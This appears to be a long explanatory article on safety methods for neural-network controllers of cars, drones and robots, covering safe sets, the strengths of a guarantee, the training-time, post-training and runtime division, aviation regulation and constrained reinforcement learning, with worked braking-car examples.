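# Why safety methods for learned controllers are divided into training-time, post-training and runtime approaches

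## What a learned controller is and when it counts as safe

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. Engineers train it on recorded examples or by trial and error instead of writing out its rules. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes running such controllers on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a Crazyflie, a very small drone. Training can produce skills that nobody knows how to program by hand, but engineers can't tell by inspecting the finished network what it will do in a situation it has not met. Researchers have proposed many methods for making these controllers safe, and usually sort them by whether they act during training, after it, or while the controller is running. Comparing these methods requires being fairly exact about what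 the controller does and what "safe" means for it.

### The controller and the closed loop

The state of a system is a list of numbers that suffices to describe it now and to predict what it does next. For a drone that would include position, tilt and speed. An action is whatever the controller can set afresh at each control cycle, such as the torque of a motor. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state:

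xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here x is the state, u is the action, k counts the control cycles, and w is the disturbance. In *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024), w covers everything that makes the prediction uncertain, such as wind, a worn motor or error in the model.

A policy is a function π from states to actions, so that uₖ = π(xₖ), and a learned controller is a policy produced by training. In a common kind of neural network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) starts from the known fact that such a network is a continuous, piecewise affine function. This means that the network divides the space of states into regions with flat sides, and inside each region the action is a weighted sum of the state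 variables plus a constant. The difficulty is that a network can have an enormous number of these regions.

A controller and the system it controls form a closed loop, because each action changes the state the controller sees next. If the controller steers slightly wrong, it has to steer next from a slightly worse state, possibly one that never came up in training, and its next error may be larger. A classifier doesn't have this problem, since mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph comes next. So a low error rate on recorded states is only weak evidence that a controller is safe. Safety depends on the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states that the closed loop runs through from a given start.

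Two training methods are common. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each step. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high total reward over the run become more likely. Early actions are close to random, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that an ordinary learner tries undesired actions many times before it finds better ones. In imitation learning, someone records what a human driver or a trusted controller did in many states, and the algorithm fits the network to reproduce those actions. Neither method includes a step where someone specifies what the controller must never do.

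### A car approaching an obstacle

A car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle and must stop within 2 metres of it without hitting it. The state is the gap d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The action is an acceleration between −5 and +2 m/s², and the car cannot reverse.

The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur. Here it is the set of states with d < 0, where the front of the car is past the face of the obstacle. A car that comes to rest just touching the obstacle does not count as having hit it. Designers choose the unsafe set, and for most systems it is the easy part of the specification.

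At full braking the car loses 5 m/s every second, so from speed v it stops after v/5 seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/10 metres, or 40 metres from 20 m/s. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and the obstacle is only 30 metres away. The car has not hit anything yet, but even if it brakes fully from this moment, it will reach the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s. This state belongs to the losing set, which contains the states from which no controller can avoid the unsafe set.

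Roboticists have other names for the losing set, such as the region of inevitable collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, works through the same one-dimensional case with a unit braking force, where stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, and notes that the region grows with the square of the speed while the obstacle stays the same size. *Inevitable collision states* gives an equivalent definition that also covers moving obstacles. The losing set is larger than the obstacle because the machine has momentum, and the two would coincide if it could stop instantly.

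The remaining states, those with d ≥ v²/10, form a safe set. A safe set must lie outside the unsafe set, and every state in it must allow some action that keeps the system in the set. Hsu and colleagues call such a set controlled-invariant. Here that action is full braking, which shrinks the gap and the stopping distance equally, by v metres per second, so a car that has enough room to stop continues to have enough. The difference d − v²/10 measures the spare room, and runtime methods use functions of this kind, called barrier functions.

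A system normally has many safe sets. The states with d ≥ v²/5 also form one, suited to a driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², and the states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle form another. The largest safe set is d ≥ v²/10, and a collision is unavoidable from every state outside it.

### Why checking one action at a time fails

Checking only whether an action causes a collision before the next decision is not enough to establish that it is safe. Suppose a car that decides every half second is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 metres ahead, and it accelerates at 2 m/s². Half a second later the gap is 39.75 metres and the speed is 21 m/s. The action passes the test because there has been no collision, but stopping from 21 m/s takes 44.1 metres, so the car is now in the losing set.

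After that, the test can't prevent a collision, because the car will hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can. At each of the next five decisions, the test still passes every available action, since none would bring the car to the obstacle within half a second. That includes full acceleration, which would make the collision worse. At the sixth decision, two and a half seconds after the mistake, the test rejects every action.

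An action should be judged by whether it leads to a state in the safe set. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, with half a second between decisions, holding the speed is allowed but any acceleration is not. Krasowski and colleagues define an action as safe in general if every state it may lead to meets the specification and has at least one safe action available. Because this definition is recursive, a controller that starts in a safe state and takes only safe actions will have one available at every later step. Applying the definition requires knowing every state an action can lead to, and computing these reachable sets is a large part of verification.

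The car is a simple example because its losing set has a one-line formula. A vehicle moving in two dimensions can also swerve, so its direction of travel matters. LaValle imagines a small aircraft that flies into a branching cave too narrow to turn in. Every state inside the cave may be lost, along with every state outside from which the aircraft can no longer avoid entering. He adds that sampling-based planners, which search by trying out many motions, do not compute the losing set because it is too complicated. Much of the difficulty in this field is finding a set of states that is provably safe and still large enough to work in.

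### Safe, useful and stable

A car parked 30 metres from the obstacle is useless, but it still counts as perfectly safe because the definition of safety does not require usefulness.

The distinction between safety and liveness properties comes from the theory of computer programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defined a safety property as a statement that something will not happen and a liveness property as a statement that something must happen. For example, "the car never hits the obstacle" is a safety property, and "the car eventually stops at the obstacle" is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the difference precise. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite part of a run,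 so watching a parked car for an hour cannot refute the claim that it will eventually arrive.

They also proved that every property of a program's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice, the two require different proofs. Proving safety requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as d ≥ v²/10. Proving liveness requires a measure of progress that cannot keep decreasing forever.

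Control researchers use "safety" and "liveness" more loosely. Sun and Shoukry require their controllers to avoid all obstacles at all times, which they call safety, and to reach a goal region within T steps, which they call liveness. Under the 1985 definition, the second requirement is strictly a safety property too, because a missed deadline can't be undone. The looser usage does little harm, since its purpose is to distinguish avoiding bad states from completing the task, and a controller can do either without the other.

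Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Researchers who report zero collisions should therefore also report how often the system finished its task.

Stability is a third notion, and the easiest to confuse with safety. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the common version as the requirement that the system stay close to a desired state or converge to it. Suppose the car can reverse, and its controller aims for a gap of 1 metre but overshoots by 3 metres before backing up and settling there. This controller is stable, but the car would hit the obstacle on the first overshoot. The parked car, by contrast, is safe but never approaches the desired gap. Stability analysis can still produce a safe set if it finds a region around the target that the closed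 loop never leaves and that region lies clear of the unsafe set.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Disturbances and varying starts mean that one policy produces many different runs, so a claim of safety has to say something about all of them together. Brunke and colleagues distinguish levels of safety, and Krasowski and colleagues divide the field in much the same way. Three strengths of guarantee matter most:

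- On average: every unsafe event carries a cost, and the expected total cost of a run stays below a limit, E[Σ cost] ≤ limit.
- With high probability: the chance that a run never enters the unsafe set is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.
- In every case covered by the model: no start state and no disturbance that the model allows leads to the unsafe set.

The car example shows how much these can differ. Suppose every run begins 100 metres from the obstacle, with the car travelling at 20 m/s in 199 runs out of 200 and at 25 m/s in the other. The policy holds its speed until the gap is down to 42 metres, then brakes fully. A network trained to imitate drivers who nearly always arrive at 20 m/s could plausibly learn a rule like this. At 20 m/s the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle, as the task requires. At 25 m/s it needs 62.5 metres to stop but has only 42, so it hits the obstacle at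 about 14 m/s.

If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per run, the policy meets the first guarantee, since its expected cost is 0.005. It also meets the second if δ is 1 per cent. It fails the third because every approach at 25 m/s ends in a crash, even though the car was well inside the safe set at 100 metres and could have avoided the crash by braking earlier. The average does not distinguish this systematic fault from chance failures.

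Damage can also vary widely between runs even when the average is within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right does neither and ends the run. If the limit is 5 units of damage in every run, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit is 5 units on average, the best policy goes left each time with probability 5/6. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about one run in three, because the probability of going left at least six times is (5/6)^6.

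In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) set out an inequality that links the first two strengths: the probability of ever entering the unsafe set is at most the expected number of steps spent in it. A limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps therefore caps the probability of failure at 1 per cent, but a limit of 5 gives no useful cap because a probability can never exceed 1. A low probability of failure does not guarantee a low expected count, since a policy that fails in one run out of a thousand and then stays in the unsafe set for 500 steps has an expected count of 0.5. Mestres and colleagues therefore treat the two as different requirements, even though a suitable choice of cost can make the first imply the second.

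A probability of safety also has to be defined over a period, such as a single time step or a whole run. Brunke and colleagues write their probabilistic constraint for each time step, whereas Hsu and colleagues first write theirs for the whole run. If a controller has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe at each step, independently of the other steps, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of staying safe throughout a run of 1,000 steps.

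How strong a guarantee needs to be depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept rare failures in a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of them in cars, where dangerous events are mostly rare and can be missed entirely by a statistical assessment. That seems right, but the third guarantee also has a limit, because it applies only to what is "covered by the model". The safe set of the braking car assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes about 67 metres, so a car with a gap of 50 metres cannot stop in time, even though the formula counts it as safe.

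## Why the methods are divided by stage

Safety methods are divided by the stages a learned controller goes through. The network's weights change during training, engineers then freeze them, and the frozen network controls a machine at runtime. The methods differ because at each stage engineers have different information, a different amount of time, and a different object to make claims about.

### Where the division comes from

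Sun and Shoukry open their paper by sorting earlier work into three approaches, and they find a fault in each. Some researchers build safety into training, for instance by changing the reward or constraining the optimisation, but this gives no provable guarantee about the resulting controller. Others verify the trained network with tools such as constraint solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Verification can give strong guarantees, but it does not produce a safe controller. A third group restricts the controller's output to safe actions during operation. Sun and Shoukry object that these methods require heavy computation, suit only certain controller structures, or need particular assumptions about the system.

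A year earlier, Shoukry co-wrote *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020), which groups the methods slightly differently. It also has one group for changes to the training algorithm and one for the verification of trained networks, but its remaining group contains methods that borrow from control theory, regardless of the stage at which they act. This group includes barrier functions, reachability analysis and Lyapunov methods, which prove stability with a quantity that shrinks along every trajectory. The 2021 paper keeps most of this group and relabels it "online intervention".

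The stage labels are partly layered over an older grouping by technique, and the two correspond only loosely. Sun and Shoukry list a 2018 Lyapunov method by Chow and colleagues among the online interventions. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for trained policies, cites the same work as an example of training-time safety. Both placements are defensible, because a Lyapunov condition can shape what a policy learns and also limit which actions it may output.

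One of the three complaints, that work on a finished network stops at a verdict, is out of date. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the information from a failed verification to patch the controller. They also explain why training-time and runtime methods don't make such repair redundant. Retraining changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new failures, while blocking an action just before the unsafe state may come too late, because the mistake happened many steps earlier.

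*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) also divides related work into these three categories, though in a different order, covering runtime shields, safety during training and formal verification. Papers that propose a single method often use the terms "training-time", "post-training" and "runtime" to classify it.

Broad surveys organize the field in other ways. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) arranges it by topic, while Brunke and colleagues and Krasowski and colleagues each use their own scheme. The division by stage is a widespread convention for relating a method to similar ones, but it is not the field's agreed taxonomy.

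### The argument for dividing by stage

Sun and Shoukry state the division without defending it. A defence needs five premises:

1. The weights change during training, stay fixed afterwards, and are still fixed while the controller runs.
2. Engineers have data and a simulator during training, the whole network and a model of the system after it, and a measurement of the current state at runtime.
3. The time available for a safety computation falls from days to milliseconds.
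4. The guarantee covers an average over many runs, then every listed starting state, then the run now under way.
5. Certification assesses a fixed design.

| | During training | After training | At runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Changing | Fixed | Fixed, unless the controller keeps learning |
| Information | Recorded data, a simulator | The whole network, a model of the system | The current state, the proposed action, a model of the system |
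| Time for computation | Hours to days | Hours to days | One control cycle, often milliseconds |
| Usual guarantee | An average over runs | Every listed starting state | The run now under way |
| Weakness named by Sun and Shoukry | No proof about the result | Assesses a controller without producing a safe one | Heavy computation, restrictive assumptions |
| What a certifier can examine | The data and the training process | The finished network | The filter and its backup controller |

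These differences matter for the car that holds its speed until the gap is down to 42 metres and then brakes. Its policy already meets the limit of 0.01 collisions per run, so a training algorithm that enforces only that limit does not correct it.

A verifier that works on the finished policy checks whether v²/10 exceeds 42 at any approach speed from 20 to 25 m/s, regardless of how often each speed occurs. This happens above about 20.5 m/s, so the verifier would reject the policy. It could also report exactly which speeds are safe.

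A runtime filter works without information about the frequencies or the policy's braking rule. When it measures a speed of 25 m/s, it starts braking by the time the gap has shrunk to 62.5 metres, 20.5 metres earlier than the policy would. That prevents this collision, but it doesn't fix the fault in the policy or show which other speeds would have triggered it.

All five premises have some truth in this example, but each has exceptions, and some of the best methods are among those exceptions.

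### Controllers that keep learning

Freezing the weights matters because a proof about a network applies only to the weights that were verified. Suppose someone verifies that the car stops safely from 20 m/s, and a later update changes the policy slightly, moving the braking point from 42 metres before the obstacle to 39. The proof no longer applies, and because the car needs 40 metres to stop, it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

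Control engineers have long used adaptive control, in which the controller keeps adjusting its own parameters during operation. Brunke and colleagues describe how a Lyapunov function can guarantee that such a system is stable even as the parameters change. The proof covers the rule for updating the parameters, so it does not depend on their final values. But the engineer must know the form of the uncertainty in advance, for example that only the mass of a payload is unknown. In robust control, by contrast, the engineer looks for one controller that works for every disturbance within given bounds, and leaves it unchanged after the design.

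Some methods also let a little learning continue during operation. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods struggle to keep a policy safe from learning through operation. Their method trains a policy on recorded data and then, during operation, cautiously tunes only its target returns, a few numbers that set the returns the policy aims for. They model the link between target and actual returns with Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate their own uncertainty, and prove that the tuning is safe with high probability.

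Many systems fall between the extremes. Brunke and colleagues distinguish learning while the robot operates from learning in batches between trials. In batch learning, the controller stays fixed during each trial, and the three stages repeat. Each new version then needs its own verification, unless one proof covers every version the training could produce.

A proof can hold even if the controller's weights change, as long as it includes limits on how they may change. But few learning algorithms for large networks come with such limits, so in practice freezing the weights is still the easiest way to have a fixed controller to verify.

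### What engineers know at each stage

A learner can work with very little prior knowledge. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the main advantage of methods that treat safety as a soft constraint is that they need no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings, since the learner picks up safety from experience. A verifier needs a model to work out where every action leads, but it can examine the whole network. A runtime filter works from the current state, so it has to deal with only one gap and one speed, whereas the verifier has to cover all of them. The filter may also have information that was unavailable at design time. For example, a car that measures its own deceleration on a wet road could detect that the brakes are giving 3 m/s² when the designers assumed 5.

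A filter that also runs during training is a counterexample to this division. The test d ≥ v²/10 doesn't depend on the weights, so the car can apply it to a half-trained policy in a simulator as well as to a finished one on a road. Ferlez and colleagues use their filter both during and after training. In a method by Saunders and others, a human watches the learner and blocks dangerous actions until a second model has been trained on enough of these decisions to take over. Xiang and colleagues discuss this method alongside runtime monitoring, whereas Sun and Shoukry list it under safety in training.

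A runtime filter also requires much work before the run. Someone has to derive the car's safe set from its braking power, and for a harder system this may take far longer than anything the filter does at runtime. Ferlez and colleagues verify their barrier function on a model of the vehicle before building the filter from it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) assigns the synthesis of monitors and safety constraints to verification, and their execution to a separate runtime layer. A method can therefore act on the controller at a different stage from the one where engineers do most of the work. Sorting methods by when they act still helps someone decide what hardware and sensors the finished machine needs.

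### How much time there is

Verification is usually done after training because it takes so much computation. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) note in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type that sets negative values to zero. Every known algorithm for such problems has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. Verification is even harder when the controller is analysed together with the system it controls. Kresse and colleagues note that computing the exact set of states a system can reach is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

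Practical tools avoid this by over-approximating. They compute a set that is certain to contain every reachable state but may contain others, because a looser set is faster to compute. An engineer who accepts the looser set can also use verification at other stages.

Chaudhury and colleagues use verification during training. In one experiment, they train a small network to drive a simple simulated vehicle to a goal past two obstacles. In each of 20,000 rounds of training, they compute boxes that contain the vehicle's possible states over its next 24 steps, and penalise boxes that overlap an obstacle. They also penalise large boxes. Two policies, one trained with a strong size penalty and one with a weak penalty, moved the vehicle almost identically, but the fast verifier produced much tighter boxes for the first. How hard a controller is to verify therefore depends partly on how engineers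 trained it. The penalties don't prove that a policy is safe, and Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that training may produce one that breaks the specification, so engineers still have to check the final weights.

Verification can also happen at runtime. Xiang and colleagues report an algorithm by Bak and others that computes reachable sets in tens of milliseconds while the system operates. It returns a rough over-approximation early and refines it while time remains. A designer can safely stop it at any point because even the roughest set contains every state the system could reach. Stopping early occasionally causes a false alarm, in which the trusted backup controller takes over although the learned controller would have been safe.

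So the time available determines how precise the answer will be, not which technique an engineer can use. Precision directly affects usefulness. If a rushed calculation overestimates the car's stopping distance by 10 metres, the filter brakes 10 metres too early on every approach, and a car that is supposed to stop within 2 metres of the obstacle fails its task.

Xiang and colleagues also give a reason to monitor at runtime whatever verification leaves unchecked, however fast the tools are. They think it unrealistic to expect that anyone will ever verify all parts of an autonomous system, and judge the task far harder than formally verifying every component of a microprocessor with billions of transistors. Nobody is likely to write down every specification, and the computation needed for checking typically grows exponentially with the size of the system. Faster tools have not weakened this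 argument in the eight years since, because the networks have also grown.

### What the guarantee covers

The table links training with averages, verification with all listed starting states, and runtime methods with the current run. The best counterexample to the first link comes from Sun and Shoukry, who criticize training-time methods for lacking a provable guarantee but present a training method that provides one. Their method forces the weights during training into a family of controllers already proved safe on a model.

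Their criticism is still fair for the methods they list, such as reward shaping and constrained policy optimisation, but it does not apply to training in general. Their own method also goes beyond training. The safety proof holds by construction, but whether the robot reaches its goal depends on the quality of the data and the training, so they need to verify the resulting network and retrain parts of it if it fails.

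Krasowski and colleagues survey provably safe reinforcement learning, a class of methods with hard safety guarantees during learning. To qualify, a method must prevent the learner from taking any unsafe action, both in training and in operation. These methods matter most when a real robot does the learning, because a crash early in training can destroy hardware or injure someone.

*DEPLOY-RL* is an exception in the other direction. It examines a policy after training, when a proof for all starting states might seem the natural aim, but offers a statistical guarantee instead. An operator specifies the conditions the controller will have to handle, and the method recommends deploying the policy, deferring to a fallback controller, or rejecting the policy. The guarantee is only as good as the match between the specified conditions and the real ones.

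Proving a worst-case guarantee, rather than estimating an average, requires a model with known bounds. Samples alone support only statements about frequencies. Two hundred recorded approaches can be used to estimate how often the car crashes, but they can't rule out a crash at a speed that none of them included. Ruling one out requires a bound that also holds in the unseen cases, such as a minimum braking force. Most training methods don't use such a model, so they mostly provide averages, while verifiers can't work without one. The kind of guarantee a method provides therefore tends strongly to depend on the stage at which it is applied.

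### What regulators certify

Aviation is the clearest test of the premise about certification, because its authorities approve systems before they fly. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out the approach of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Air Current describes it as a 31-page "living document" that came out quietly at a meeting of specialists on 24 July, while slides from the FAA (2024) date the first official release to August 2024.

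The FAA's roadmap for AI safety in aircraft includes a guiding principle that distinguishes learned AI, which is static once in operation, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports the agency's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile. The roadmap also makes the system designer and the AI developer responsible for meeting the requirements. This responsibility is much easier to accept for a fixed network, since the designer of an adapting one has to answer for behaviour that did not exist at approval.

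This supports the premise, but only as a planning principle. The roadmap describes how the FAA intends to develop assurance methods and is not a certification rule. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency expected to follow it in late 2024 with a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI and to discuss early on a path to certification.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards binding rules. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the framework covers systems that learn from data, through methods including supervised and unsupervised learning.

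The proposal is aimed at AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). A network that flies an aircraft without a human partner seems to fall outside both levels. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, adds that the agency planned a second notice for 2026 to bring the generic framework into the regulations for each aviation domain.

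Even where a regulator insists on a fixed design, the network need not be fixed. An engineer can certify a runtime filter together with its backup controller and leave the learned controller outside the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. The standards body ASTM International has a similar practice for aircraft, F3269, on bounding the behaviour of complex functions by run-time assurance. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) favours this approach because developers update learned components too often to certify the full loop again each time, and would like to retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety argument.

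Wan and colleagues show that this fails with one natural design. Suppose a filter tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5 per cent of the time. Many planners respond to a rejection by proposing another action. If every proposal is unsafe and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95ᵏ after k proposals, or 40 per cent for 10 proposals and 92 per cent for 50. A new network that merely retries more often than the old one would therefore make the same certified filter less safe, even if no one intended any harm.

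Their remedy is for the filter to certify a whole set of actions and bound the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The learned controller may then choose any action from the set. If the controller can reach the actuators only through the filter, and engineers have certified the backup controller at design time, the bound on the risk holds for any network. A worse network leads to more interventions and fewer completed tasks, but does not raise the bound.

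The braking car meets the condition easily as long as it measures its gap and speed exactly. The accelerations that keep it in the safe set form an interval, and every action in that interval is safe no matter how many times the controller retries. If the sensors are noisy, the car has to restrict the interval to accelerations that are safe for every gap and speed consistent with the measurements. All the statistical risk then comes from estimating the state.

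The need for a fixed design explains why developers separate training from everything after it, but it is not a reason to prefer verifying the network over filtering its actions. If developers update the controller every month, the same need favours filtering.

### Other ways to group the methods

Verification plays no part in the oldest rival scheme. According to Krasowski and colleagues, García and Fernández were the first to try to classify the field's methods. In 2015 they separated methods that modify the optimisation criterion (what the learner maximises) from methods that modify exploration (trying out actions to see what they do).

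In the car, a penalty for collisions changes the criterion. The car will still collide many times in training, because the penalty has no effect until the learner incurs it. A rule that the car may only try accelerations that keep it in the safe set changes the exploration and prevents those collisions. The division by stage puts both methods under training, which hides a difference that matters greatly when training on a real machine. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses the two categories as headings, though the field has changed. Brunke and colleagues estimate that the literature on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years of the previous review.

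Brunke and colleagues sort methods into three groups by how much the engineer knows beforehand. Methods in one group start from a model of the robot and use data to reduce the model's uncertainty, which typically yields a probabilistic or a hard guarantee. Those in another use no model and only encourage safe behaviour, for example by penalising dangerous actions. Methods in the third group certify a learned controller that was designed without regard to safety, either by constraining its policy or by correcting its output using a known safe backup.

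This scheme shows more clearly that stronger guarantees require more prior knowledge. It is less useful for planning a deployment, because its certification category combines methods that restrict the policy itself with methods that need a second controller on board for as long as the machine operates.

Krasowski and colleagues classify methods by the strength of their guarantee, which can be soft, probabilistic or hard. This scheme suits readers who start from how serious a failure would be. Probabilistic methods are useful where nobody can put firm bounds on sensor or model errors. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues covers methods that keep the system safe while it learns, so it leaves out those that only verify policies already learned.

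Zheng and colleagues, finally, make testing a separate part of their scheme, alongside system construction and verification. All three parts feed a runtime layer. The usual three stages have no natural place for testing, although engineers test simulators, finished networks and filters, and often use a failed test to decide what to verify next. The scheme has no separate part for safe training because it covers systems built around large pretrained models, which the architecture keeps from direct control.

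Each of these schemes is better than the division by stage for the question it was built around, but the division by stage is more useful for working out what an engineer can still do. A company that buys a finished controller it cannot retrain is unable to use any training-time method, including those with proofs. If it has access to the weights, it can verify the network and perhaps repair it. If it can only feed in states and observe actions, it can still test the controller and filter its actions.

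## Safety as a constraint during training

An engineer can change a controller's training objective to penalise unsafe events. Methods that do this need no model of the system, and they differ mainly in how they set the penalty.

### Choosing the size of a penalty

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. Suppose the car loses one point of reward for every second it takes and P points for a collision. A policy that brakes late collides in one run out of 200, while a cautious policy never collides but takes a second longer. The penalty lowers the late-braking policy's expected reward by P/200, so training favours the cautious policy only if P exceeds 200. If the late-braking policy collided in one run out of 2,000, P would have to exceed 2,000.

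The engineer has to choose P before training, without knowing how often the policies will collide or how much time caution takes. A very large P doesn't solve this, because most approaches early in training end in a collision, and the learner can then improve its reward fastest by staying parked.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both failures in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a smaller safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it earned the reward but incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

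Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general, because you can't convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before running the algorithm. They add that a fixed penalty ignores safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

### Setting a limit instead

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps cost separate from reward and puts a limit on it:

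maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected total reward of a run under the policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. In the car example, each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01. The engineer now chooses a tolerable collision rate instead of deciding how many seconds a collision is worth. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

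Most algorithms discount future costs by multiplying a cost that occurs t steps into the run by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the car decides ten times a second. A collision four and a half seconds into the run then counts as about 0.64 instead of 1, so a discounted limit of 0.01 permits such collisions in nearly 1.6 per cent of runs. Researchers who train with discounted costs should therefore also report undiscounted ones.

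If the system has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. Neural network policies for continuous systems require a method that improves the policy step by step.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint back into a penalty, but adjusts the size of the penalty during training. It works with the expression

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

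where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Adjust the weights to increase J(π) − λJ_C(π), keeping λ fixed.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)), where α is a step size.

Suppose the car collides in 5 per cent of the runs in a batch, the limit is 0.01 and the step size is 10. The multiplier rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4. If it was 2.0, the car loses 2.4 points for a collision in the next round. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, and notes that an engineer can add this method to a standard algorithm with few code changes. A common version, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how much each update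 can change the policy.

The multiplier can take a long time to reach the right value, and it may not stay there. Suppose the late-braking policy collides in 5 per cent of runs and caution again takes an extra second, so that the cautious policy scores better only once λ exceeds 20. Starting from zero and rising by 0.4 a round, λ needs about 50 rounds to reach 20, and the car keeps colliding in 5 per cent of runs until then. Then the policy becomes cautious, the measured collision rate drops to zero, and λ falls by 0.1 a round until late braking scores better again. In the long run, one round of late braking follows every four rounds of caution. The average collision rate is then exactly 1 per cent, but no single policy has that rate. An engineer who stopped training at the wrong moment would be left with the policy that collides in 5 per cent of runs.

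A real network changes more gradually than this, which can make the swings larger because λ keeps rising while the policy is still adapting. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings using control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it acts as an integral controller, and integral controllers are known to oscillate when badly tuned. Proofs that the method converges also assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

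One proposal adds two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing. Together with the existing integral term, they form a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which is standard in industry. The penalty can then rise as soon as the cost starts to climb, before violations accumulate. In a simulated task where the ordinary method oscillated throughout training, the added terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

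### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy the constraint, not only the final one. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), computes a new multiplier at each update instead of adjusting the previous one.

The difficulty is predicting the cost of a policy that nobody has run yet. CPO estimates it from runs of the current policy, by asking how much more or less cost would follow if the new policy chose the actions in the states that the current one visited. The estimate is good only if the two policies behave similarly, since a very different policy would visit other states. Each update therefore maximises the estimated reward under two conditions:

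- The estimated cost of the new policy is at most d.
- The average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most δ.

The policies that meet the second condition form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the current policy satisfies the constraint, the new one satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε measures how much the new policy's choice of actions changes the expected future cost in the state where this change is largest. The bound therefore allows violations, but limits their size.

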